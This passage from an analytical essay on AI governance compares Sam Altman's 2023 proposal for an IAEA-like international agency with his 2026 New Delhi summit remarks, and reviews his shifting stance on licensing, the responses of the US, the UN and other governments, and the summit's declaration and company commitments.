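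Between 2023 and 2026, Altman's forecast shortened from within ten years to a couple of years, but his 2026 call left out the threshold, the list of powers and the path to creation that his 2023 proposal had given the agency. One would expect a shorter forecast to come with a more detailed plan, because an agency that the world might need in 2028, rather than 2033, has to have a mandate, members and staff very soon.

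The two forecasts are not quite comparable, however. Almost three of the eight years' difference is time that had passed between them, so the forecast date moved by about five years, from 2033 to 2028. OpenAI had already brought it forward in July 2023, when it wrote in the Superalignment announcement that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". The forecasts are also about different systems. AI that beats experts in most domains might still fall short of superintelligence as OpenAI defined it in 2023, though the "early versions" of 2026 might too. Even so, the change is large, and the dates all moved earlier.

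Altman also became less certain that the world would need the agency at all. In 2023 he and his co-authors wrote that "we are likely to eventually need" one. In New Delhi he said he expected that the world "may need" one. He also dropped the word "eventually", as one would expect if superintelligence was close.

The stages proposed in 2023 were far from complete. Companies had only partly kept the voluntary commitments they made in Seoul, and the US Congress had not followed with national rules. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported in September that Congress still had not established the "basic framework" Altman had expected after he testified in 2023. If superintelligence was a couple of years away in February, there was hardly time to finish the stages one after another. Altman did not say in New Delhi whether he still wanted to follow that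 order.

Altman took his description of the agency's work from a different part of the 2023 proposal. There, "coordination" meant an agreement among developers, through a joint project or a yearly limit, while the IAEA-like authority would inspect and restrict. In 2026, Altman assigned coordination to the IAEA-like body and left out inspection. Someone who knew only the speech might picture a forum where governments consult each other, which is much easier to set up than an inspectorate but does much less.

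Altman also added rapid response, which the 2023 proposal does not mention. That proposal was about preventing disasters before anyone built the systems that could cause them. A body that responds quickly to changing circumstances could still do preventive work, for example by tightening its rules as soon as a new model turned out to be dangerous. But it could also be purely reactive, which OpenAI said in 2023 would not be enough.

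A broader remit can be a weakness. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article on the UN's options, advises against an overly broad global AI agency without a specific mandate. That warning applies to a body for the "international coordination of AI", because each government could read its own priorities into the phrase and object to everyone else's. It hardly applies to the authority proposed in 2023, which had one purpose and a short list of exclusions.

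### Open-source biology

Altman's worries had also changed. In 2023 he wanted to protect open-source projects below the threshold from regulation, but in New Delhi he warned about open-source biology models. Whether the kind of agency proposed in 2023 would cover a dangerous biology model depends on how developers trained it and how the agency defined the threshold.

Some of these models would be large general-purpose systems that also know a great deal of biology. Training one could take enough compute to cross the threshold, and the agency could then test it before release. If it failed, the agency could forbid its developers to publish the files, because an open release is the widest degree of deployment. The ban would work only if it came before the files were published.

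A specialised model is harder to catch. Its developers might train it only on genetic sequences or proteins, with a small fraction of the compute that a frontier model needs, and an agency that watched compute and electricity would not notice it. Detection also gets harder as better methods reduce the compute needed for training. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023, which is the threshold, and the number halves every year. By 2026 it takes 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the threshold, although the model is just as dangerous.

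A capability threshold would solve part of the problem, because the ability to design a pathogen could be enough to put a model over it. But the agency would then have to find and test many modest models, including those of university laboratories and hobbyists. OpenAI set its 2023 threshold high to avoid regulating such developers.

In 2026 Altman left pathogens to resilience, not to the agency, so it would be unfair to say he contradicted the 2023 proposal. An agency could oversee the few largest projects while public health measures dealt with everything else. But the reasoning behind the 2023 exemption had weakened. OpenAI had justified it by comparing the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. That comparison doesn't hold for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, even if the model is nowhere near superintelligence.

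The change might also explain the new emphasis on speed, though Altman did not make this connection. If dangerous models can appear outside the few projects an agency watches, the agency needs to react to them quickly.

### Did the speech assume the earlier text?

Perhaps Altman thought he didn't need to repeat the details. The speech was short, and his phrase "something like the IAEA" is almost word for word the one from 2023. If so, the New Delhi sentence was a reminder of a proposal that OpenAI had published and never withdrawn.

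Later reports give this some support. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) reported that Altman wanted a body "to monitor advanced AI systems". That sounds more like the authority proposed in 2023, but the article mixes the keynote with his interview the next day, and the phrase may be the reporter's. In July 2026 he proposed an international forum and named the IAEA as one of three models for it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information, said in October that he had told staff he leaned towards an IAEA-like body. The article described inspections above a capability threshold, as in 2023, but this may be the outlet's own explanation of the idea.

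Lack of time is a weak excuse, however. The 2023 paragraph about the authority covers the threshold, all four powers, the tracking of compute, the stages and the purpose in about 140 words, which take roughly a minute to read aloud. Altman could have fitted in a shorter version by cutting one of his remarks about future jobs. He also didn't refer to the 2023 text, and probably few of the ministers and delegates in the hall knew it well enough to supply the missing details.

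The charitable reading also explains some gaps better than others. Altman may well have left out audits and security levels because he took them for granted, but it is harder to believe that he did the same with the agency's purpose, because the rest of the speech suggested a different one. The agency proposed in 2023 was meant to reduce existential risk, and its restrictions on deployment would have kept most people from using some systems. In New Delhi Altman was more concerned about concentrated power, and an agency designed to prevent that might need strong limits on its own powers, including some that OpenAI had wanted to give it in 2023.

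## Has Altman been consistent about regulation?

Between May 2023 and the New Delhi speech, Altman kept asking for some form of international coordination over the most powerful AI, and he always wanted to spare small developers. But he changed his position on licensing. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency that could license AI models and revoke the licences. Two years later he told the Senate that a government system of prior approval would be "disastrous".

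Someone can favour an international inspection agency but oppose a federal licensing office, or want a national law but no state laws, so the table tracks three questions separately. It includes statements by both OpenAI and Altman.

| | International agency for the most powerful AI | National licensing | State and sectoral rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May–June 2023 | For, with the IAEA as a precedent | For, above a threshold | For a national privacy law and labels on AI-made images |
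| May–August 2024 | For, with other models besides the IAEA | Wants safety tests for powerful models, run by an agency | OpenAI opposes California's safety bill |
| April–May 2025 | "International coordination" | Against prior approval; for a "light touch" federal framework | Against 50 sets of state rules |
| November 2025 | Coordination among several countries' existing agencies | No licence proposed | Against a "50-state patchwork" |

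### From an agency to "coordination"

Altman brought up the IAEA at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, six days before OpenAI published its proposal. He said the United States should act first, but that "to be effective we do need something global", which he admitted sounded naive. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he thought it could work because few chips are good enough for the job and the United States has power over the companies involved, so it could set standards that other countries would need to join. He had roughly outlined how national rules could lead to international ones, which OpenAI's proposal did not do.

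Altman was flexible even then about the form international regulation should take. When Senator Lindsey Graham said that no world organisation would get this right without dealing with China, Altman replied that it didn't "necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some set of controls had global effect. Three weeks later, in New Delhi, he suggested that India could lead the discussion of global AI regulation because it was hosting that year's G20 summit, Business Standard reported.

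Altman came closest to describing a bargain like the IAEA's in May 2024. In Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), he imagined a deal "in both directions", in which a group of countries would all build data centres and accept "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic potential harms, as countries had done with nuclear material. He wanted the United States to lead the group but let many others in, and he hoped for an agreement with China on the highest-level safety issues. On the All-In podcast the same month, he called for an international agency that would look at the most powerful systems and ensure "reasonable safety testing", according to Business Insider. He expected AI to be capable of serious global harm in the "not-so-distant future".

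By July 2024 he was writing more about rivalry. His article in The Washington Post presented a choice between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI", as Ma (2024) recounted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. He still mentioned the IAEA, but as an idea he had "spoken in the past about", in a passage quoted in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). He also offered a second model, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which the US government set up in 1998. ICANN coordinates the internet's names and addresses and, unlike the IAEA, does not carry out inspections. Presenting AI as a contest also fits badly with the IAEA model. An agency like the IAEA is most useful when rivals belong to it, since each wants to know what the other is building, but a coalition formed to beat a rival has no obvious reason to admit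 that rival.

In 2025 Altman was vaguer. Vanderbilt University's *Sam Altman on future AI* (2025) describes a talk in which he said the world had to build institutions able to manage something so powerful, and that this "includes international coordination". That November, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it expected to have to coordinate with several governments and their specialist agencies, such as the existing AI safety institutes, if superintelligence arrived at unprecedented speed. It did not ask for a new international body. Altman revived that idea three months later in New Delhi, when he named the IAEA.

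### Licensing

At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman had three answers:

- a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away
- safety tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet
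- audits by independent experts

This went further than some in the industry wanted. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, did not think the country needed a new agency. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching AGI, not for what models could do at the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should be, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest but a capability threshold would be more accurate. Ossoff pressed him, and Altman gave as examples a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and one that can help create novel biological agents.

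In New Delhi that June, Altman repeated the request for audits, licences and safety tests before deployment. Asked whether OpenAI wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, he said smaller companies should be exempt. "The only regulation we have called for is on ourselves and people bigger," The Hindu quoted him as saying.

In 2024 he still wanted an agency, but he did not want legislators to write the details. He said on the podcast that any rules put into law would be wrong within 12 months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says the AI revolution should face regulations*. He compared AI to aeroplanes, for which people accept safety testing because many lives are at risk. He also told Brookings that he had come to prefer safety tests to compute thresholds, because much smaller models might one day do "quite impactful things".

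Altman broke from his earlier position at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union into a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman said it would be disastrous, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). He said "I don't think we need it" about having the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology set AI standards, but added that it could be helpful. Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

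Altman's answer to Cruz is defensible because Cruz asked about a European-style process for AI in general, which Altman had never wanted. At the same hearing, Altman agreed that regulation should depend on risk, and when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no. But in 2023 he had asked for licences that required tests before release, which are a form of prior approval, and his reply to Cruz made no exception for the most powerful models. He also complained that OpenAI launches some products late in Europe because of the "long process before a model can go out".

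Altman said his view of regulation had shifted. "As I've learned more about how the world works," he told Schatz, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He then returned to aeroplanes, saying that people want to trust a product without testing it themselves. But passengers can trust an airliner partly because regulators must certify its design before it carries them, so the comparison works against him.

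The politics of the hearings had changed too. In 2023 Graham himself proposed a licensing agency, and Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about it. In 2025 the chairman, Cruz, opened by attacking regulation, and Altman put aside his prepared remarks, saying Cruz had "inspired" him. Altman may have been sincere both times, but each time his position was close to that of the senators leading the discussion.

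### State and sectoral rules

Altman has never campaigned for state laws, so he had less to reverse here. At the first hearing he supported some narrower national rules. He thought a national privacy law would "be good" and should at least let people keep their data out of AI training, and he called mandatory labels on AI-generated images a great policy. In 2025 he still supported legal protection against deepfakes and told senators to take privacy "quite seriously". Senator Ed Markey objected that Altman had recently argued against setting privacy rules for AI in advance, preferring that the government respond quickly as problems appeared.

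OpenAI's biggest fight over a state law was over SB 1047, a California safety bill it opposed in August 2024. According to jeanne-s, whose personal website compares the bill with OpenAI's later policies, the company lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did. The bill would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols before deployment, and would have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI said it opposed the bill because AI regulation belonged at the federal level and the bill would create legal uncertainty and endanger innovation.

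Much of this resembles what Altman had proposed to Kennedy. The bill also would not have burdened the small developers he wanted to protect, since it was aimed at models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. OpenAI's argument for federal regulation best reconciles its opposition with his testimony, because he had asked for a national agency and not 50 state ones. The argument would be more convincing if he had kept pressing Congress for that agency, but nine months after the company opposed the bill, he told Congress he wanted "one federal framework that is light touch".

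Legislators in many states had proposed dozens of bills. Altman opposed state laws, saying he found it hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules. When Cruz asked whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws, Altman said he wasn't sure what that meant but that a single federal approach sounded great.

### The charge of asking for distant rules and fighting near ones

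A company risks little by supporting an international agency that may not exist for ten years. Critics argue that OpenAI uses such distant ideas to look responsible while it resists laws that would bind it now. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety laws, made an early version of this charge in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, its reply to the July 2024 article. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the safety part of Altman's agenda "vaporware", meaning a product that is announced but never delivered. He said Altman wanted investments that would benefit his business and made only "vague suggestions" about an international organisation in the distant future. OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August 2024.

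The charge does not fit Altman's position in 2023 very well. He was asking for a national agency that could put his own company out of business, and he wanted the United States to create it before any global body. The charge fits much better from mid-2024, when his more immediate proposals had begun to disappear but his call for an international agency remained.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe was self-interested, but it was consistent with what Altman said in public. Time magazine reported in June 2023, from documents it had obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves under the EU's AI Act. This looked bad a month after Altman's Senate testimony, but he had told the senators that even GPT-4's generation did not need licences, and GPT-3 was an older and weaker model.

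Political spending is harder to reconcile with the 2023 testimony. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of the first big donors to Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns against a patchwork of state AI laws. He gave his own money, so the donation does not prove anything about OpenAI's policy or Altman's. But Brockman was one of the three people who signed the call for an international authority, and he was paying to influence who writes AI laws in the United States.

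The argument resumed on 6 April 2026, less than seven weeks after the New Delhi speech, when OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The company described its proposals as "early and exploratory". They ranged from employee benefits to electricity grids and included auditing regimes and incident reporting for AI. On the same day, Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported critics' view that the ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism", meaning no real rules at all.

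The critics' best evidence came from California. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* argued that OpenAI's paper proposed concepts the company had "helped kill" there, and jeanne-s matched the paper's audits and incident reports to those in SB 1047. Another article from the same outlet, *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, is less persuasive on this point because it relies on lobbying by Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, rather than by OpenAI itself. It contrasted OpenAI's promises about data centres and energy with an investigation published that month, which found that Microsoft and a trade group had secured a secrecy provision in EU law on data centres' environmental impact.

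Free-market critics made the opposite complaint about the same paper. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) said its framework would "welcome vast new government powers". Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, praised its deregulatory parts and rejected what he saw as central planning. These complaints make it hard to call the paper nihilist. The accusation makes more sense if it is about conduct, that OpenAI proposes rules in papers and opposes them when they appear in bills. The Verge Today's *Openai made economic proposals heres what dc thinks of them* reports that some people in Washington took roughly this view. They considered the paper a net positive, but OpenAI's critics said it was worth little unless the company put its political influence behind it.

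### Was it one position from the start?

Altman's defenders can reply that he has always wanted strict rules for superintelligence and light ones for everything below a high threshold. On this view, he sounded stricter in 2023 because senators asked about future dangers, and more relaxed in 2025 because they asked about current products.

Altman and OpenAI have consistently called for light rules on most AI development. In May 2023 Altman told Ossoff that new laws should not stop small companies, researchers or open-source developers, and OpenAI's proposal later that month exempted everything below the threshold. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that most developers and open-source models, and almost all uses of existing technology, should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens".

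The strict half of the position changed much more. In 2023 it meant compulsory tests, independent audits and a licence that the government could revoke. In 2025 OpenAI reasoned that if superintelligence came too fast for society to adapt in the normal way, "typical regulation" probably couldn't do much. It therefore recommended close work with governments, shared safety standards among the leading companies and "accountability to public institutions". It also said that nobody should deploy a superintelligence they can't control, and that the whole field might have to slow down. None of these statements describes a rule that an official could enforce against OpenAI.

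The threshold for strict rules also seems to have risen. Under Altman's 2023 example, a model that helps someone create a new pathogen would have needed a licence, whether or not it was close to superintelligence. In November 2025, OpenAI discussed government coordination against bioterrorism mainly as part of its superintelligence scenario. It wrote that current systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%", yet it still put AI at "around today's capability levels" in the category that needs few new rules. If the threshold always stays above the models on the market, the strict rules will never apply to anyone.

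A more modest defence is that Altman learned from experience. He told Brookings in May 2024 that the predicted flood of AI misinformation had not arrived and that GPT-4 had had no large detectable effect on the economy, though he worried that people would therefore stop taking the economic danger seriously. Someone who expected worse in 2023 could reasonably want fewer rules for models like GPT-4. But this does not explain why he would want weaker rules for much more powerful models, especially as OpenAI was bringing forward its forecasts for superintelligence over the same period.

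## How did governments and the United Nations respond at the summit?

Officials in New Delhi said a lot about how to govern AI, but none of them appears to have replied to Altman. The published speeches of Michael Kratsios for the United States, António Guterres at the opening ceremony and Narendra Modi do not mention him or the IAEA. Neither do accounts of the remarks by France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and China's vice-minister, Chen Jiachang. The officials' remarks give some idea of how much support an international agency could have expected.

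The timetable explains part of the silence. Macron and Modi spoke on the morning of 19 February, before Altman's slot at 12:45 p.m. According to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), ministers from dozens of countries had a separate session from 11:15 a.m. to 1 p.m., so many who might have responded were probably in another room. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall more than half empty because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice.

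Kratsios and Guterres both spoke on 20 February, late enough to respond to Altman. Kratsios's speech sounds the most like an answer, and the press reported it alongside Altman's remarks. *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (Korea Times, 2026), for example, quoted Kratsios's rejection of global governance and ended with Altman's call for urgent regulation. But Kratsios introduced that rejection with the words "As the Trump Administration has now said many times", so he would probably have said it even if Altman had never mentioned an agency.

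### The United States rejects global governance

Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His full speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), contains several arguments that would apply to an agency like the IAEA.

Kratsios argued that AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", because these would slow its adoption. He also thought governance should serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local". This is a good argument about how schools or hospitals should use AI, but it is much weaker for a dangerous model that anyone can copy across a border, the kind of problem Altman raised when he talked about pathogens.

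Kratsios also argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He did not explain how, but the usual reasoning is that large companies can afford lawyers and audits that small ones cannot. OpenAI's 2023 proposal was meant to avoid this by exempting everyone below a high threshold. The complaint is also in tension with the rest of his speech, in which he said that America's four largest AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and invited other countries to build on American products.

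Kratsios's warning about tyranny was closer to Altman's views. He said that obsessions with risk become excuses for centralization and, "in the name of safety", make tyrannical control more likely. Altman had warned in his speech the day before that centralizing AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". But Altman thought the world might need an international body, while Kratsios thought such bodies were part of the danger.

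Kratsios described the international efforts he opposed as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The IAEA does not fit neatly into either category. Its inspections have real consequences for countries such as Japan and Brazil, while the United States chooses which of its facilities to open. An AI agency could offer the United States similar terms, but because the country has the most frontier developers, an agency that let it choose what to show would be of little use.

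Kratsios and Altman also drew nearly opposite lessons from nuclear history. Altman mentioned the IAEA as a model the world might want to follow. After calling on his audience to replace fear with hope, Kratsios said that AI must not become what nuclear power had been for decades, "a foundation for a future of abundance, abandoned and left unrealized". He was talking about power stations that were never built and did not mention nuclear weapons, which are the main reason the IAEA has inspectors.

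Someone can think that countries have been too afraid of reactors and still want somebody to check where the uranium goes. Inspections may have helped nuclear power spread, since a country has less reason to refuse a sale if someone will check what the buyer does with the reactor. The comparison is harder to apply to AI because the same model may help one person develop a vaccine and another design a pathogen.

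Kratsios said that frameworks to safeguard the public interest were necessary for Americans to trust AI. He preferred rules for particular sectors and uses, but objected to making them internationally.

### What Washington offered instead

Kratsios offered American technology as an alternative to global governance. He told other governments that real "AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology available, and that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country. He said the American AI Exports Program would help them buy chips, data centres and models from American companies, and that they would own what those companies built for them.

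He announced several additions to that programme:

- a National Champions Initiative, to combine the products of partner countries' own AI companies with American ones
- finance for developing countries from American agencies and a new World Bank fund
- a technical branch of the Peace Corps, whose volunteers would help to put AI to use in public services
- an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own

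Much of this resembles the half of the IAEA's work that Altman left out of his speech, but the IAEA attaches safeguards when it helps with a project, and Kratsios announced no such condition. The difference matters because access to compute is one of the few things an AI agency could offer in return for inspections. Altman described a similar bargain in 2024, in which countries would build data centres together and accept the "rules of the club". Few governments would join such a club for the data centres if they could get them from the United States without accepting inspections.

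India was receptive to the American approach. The Korea Times reported that the two countries issued a joint statement on the day of Kratsios's speech, promising to pursue an approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that India that week also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips. Pax Silica is limited to a group of allies, and Nolan described its purpose as countering China.

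### Guterres and the UN's own plans

In 2023, Guterres said he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He did not mention the idea in his *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, although he gave other reasons for international control. He did not want a small group of countries or "the whims of a few billionaires" to decide the future of AI.

He instead presented two initiatives that the UN General Assembly had already created. One was the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and he announced that its 40 members had now taken up their appointments. The other was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which would meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026 and give every country a voice. He also asked for a $3 billion fund to provide developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, which he said was less than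 one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue.

The Korea Times compared the scientific panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which some of OpenAI's critics had preferred as a model in 2023. Such a panel cannot send inspectors to a data centre. The Dialogue comes closer to the coordination Altman asked for, because Guterres wanted it to make progress on "common safety measures". Guterres had said in 2023 that only member states could create an agency. By 2026 they had created the panel and the Dialogue, and he may have seen little point in asking for more while the United States was attacking the Dialogue.

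Kratsios had named the Global Dialogue, which had not yet taken place, as an example of international meetings that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". On the same day, Guterres told the summit that its message should be "less hype, less fear" and more evidence. He argued that governance based on science would not slow progress, because it would let countries replace rough measures with rules suited to the actual risks. He also said that the UN wanted "to make human control a technical reality". The two men disagreed more about who should make the rules than about whether fear was a good basis for them.

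### Modi, Macron and Lula

Modi also compared AI to nuclear power, a few hours before Altman did. According to PMIndia's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the official English account of his speech, he said humanity had seen both the destruction nuclear power could cause and the good it could do. He said AI would likewise cause disruption if it lacked direction but provide solutions if given the right one. He then spoke about making AI "human-centric" rather than calling for a body like the IAEA.

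Modi's programme was called MANAV, the Hindi word for "human". The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate AI. He explained accountable governance as transparent rules and robust oversight, but didn't say who would do the overseeing. When discussing deepfakes, he said the world urgently needed global standards. He wanted digital content to carry labels, like the nutrition labels on food, telling people what AI had made.

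Modi's views on secrecy are more relevant to an agency. He said that some countries and companies consider AI a strategic asset and want to develop it confidentially, whereas India believed in open code that millions of young people could improve and make safer. The IAEA, by contrast, lets its inspectors see secrets but forbids them to disclose what they see. Open code would make some inspections unnecessary, since anyone could examine a published model, but an agency could not withdraw a published model that turned out to be dangerous. The full speech, in narendramodi.in's *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (2026), suggests that Modi was not very worried about this. He said that some people see fear in AI and others see good fortune, and he put India in the second group.

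Macron defended regulation more directly, but not on a global scale. Kapoor (2026) reports in *India AI summit* that he said Europe was determined to keep shaping "the rules of the game" with allies such as India. He promised to make protecting children from AI and digital abuse a priority of the G7, the group of rich democracies that France chaired in 2026. Davies, in *From Modi and Macron to the US*, also quotes him as saying that Europe is a safe space for investment and that "safe spaces win in the long run". China does not belong to the G7, so G7 rules would leave out one of the two countries whose developers matter most.

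Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, came closer than any other leader to supporting an international organisation. He called for global governance led by the UN (ANBA, *Brazil’s Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*) and pointed to a Chinese plan for an international organisation for AI cooperation, with a focus on developing countries. His main concern was domination by a few companies. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) quotes him as saying that when few people control the algorithms and the infrastructure, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". An agency to address that concern would have to spread technology and limit the power of companies. Checking the safety of frontier models would be a smaller part of its work, if it did this at all.

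In the ministers' session, too, many speakers wanted international cooperation, many of them to gain access to AI. South Korea's deputy prime minister said no country could tackle the challenge of AI alone. Kenya's minister asked for affordable compute, cloud capacity and research, and Canada's did not want countries to have to choose "between a hegemon and a hyperscaler" (a company that runs enormous data centres). Russia and Cuba objected to unilateral restrictions on technology. Digital Watch reported strong support in the session for working through organisations such as the UN.

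That support may have little effect. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that nearly all frontier development happens in the United States, with a little in China, so other countries have no way to force a global conversation. Most of the governments that supported cooperation had no frontier developer for an agency to inspect.

### China

China was the only government with both an official preference for multilateral governance and its own frontier developers. Chen presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, President Xi Jinping's general statement of how countries should cooperate on AI. He also promised to work with all countries on a UN resolution about helping developing countries build their AI capacity, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, or I-AIIG (2026). He said countries would have to navigate the risks of AI together.

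IAPS noted that Chen did not mention the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the international body that China had proposed and Lula praised. China had announced the proposal at the previous World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Chen did advertise the next conference. Reports before the summit had suggested that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the discussion, which could explain the omission. New Delhi was also an unpromising place to promote an organisation led by China, since India is a strategic rival and was drawing closer to the United States that week.

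Chinese experts did some work behind the scenes at the summit, although Perrigo's description of China as "all but absent" is fair for the public programme. Liang Zheng, I-AIIG's vice-dean, took part in several rounds of preparation and made recommendations on the summit's final documents. One of his colleagues attended an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety, which Brookings hosted with AI Safety Connect. Chinese specialists were evidently willing to discuss the risks of the most powerful systems, even though the text their government endorsed left those risks out.

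### The New Delhi Declaration

The summit's main diplomatic result was the New Delhi Declaration. It could hardly have been a response to Altman, because officials in Brussels circulated a draft on 10 February, nine days before his speech. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains that draft. The final version, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is almost identical apart from the list of endorsers and corrections of spelling and grammar.

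The United States and China both endorsed the summit declaration. The American endorsement surprised some observers because the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement and Kratsios had just rejected global governance. While delegates were still preparing the declaration, Common Dreams (2026) reported that the United States "apparently" would not sign it. Reporters had expected the text on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday with the American endorsement, according to Nolan.

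Reports also differ on how many signed, mainly because the number kept growing:

- On 21 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, 88 in all, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported.
- By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, which brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

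The embassy's list has 89 entries, not 91, because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two latecomers. It names the two organisations as the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The total of 91 is therefore 89 countries and these two organisations.

Many governments could agree to the declaration because it requires very little of them. Excluding the list of endorsers, it has fewer than a thousand words and uses "voluntary" ten times. The signatories mostly "recognize" things or "take note" of them, which in diplomatic language commits a government to nothing. They take note, for instance, of a charter for spreading access to AI resources and of a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy. In the section on security, they recognize "industry-led voluntary measures" and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools, benchmarks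 and good practices that anyone can use.

The summit declaration does not mention frontier AI, an omission IAPS contrasted with the declarations from Bletchley Park and Seoul. It also has nothing about superintelligence, capability thresholds, inspections or emergencies. Dias noted that it does not mention the UN or multilateralism, which Lula had come to promote. Lula was reportedly reluctant to sign it, but he did.

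Brookings read the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even though it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That is a reasonable reading, but an endorsement that requires nothing of Washington is weak evidence that it would accept anything more demanding. Kratsios had told governments on Friday that putting their own people first did not mean joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, yet the declaration his government endorsed on Saturday was close to purely symbolic. Iran also endorsed the declaration while keeping IAEA inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites.

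### What the companies promised

Companies made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on the same day as Altman's speech. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies that joined, along with four Indian developers. The commitments have very little in common with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, despite the similar name.

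In New Delhi the companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, so that policymakers can study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to improve AI testing in languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* says they kept "flexibility" in choosing their tools and methods.

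At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 organisations had made safety commitments, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds, according to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*.

| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
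| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Economic effects of AI, and how well it works across languages |
| Main promises | Assess risks, set thresholds and keep risks below them | Publish data on usage; improve tests in neglected languages |
| When a company must hold back a model | When it cannot keep the risks below its threshold | Never |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

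The Seoul commitments left companies to police themselves, but they included a limit and a consequence for exceeding it, the basic parts of an agreement that an outside body could one day check. The New Delhi commitments have neither. Usage data might help a government notice a harmful trend after a release, but a government could not use it to learn what a company is training, which the authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have needed to know.

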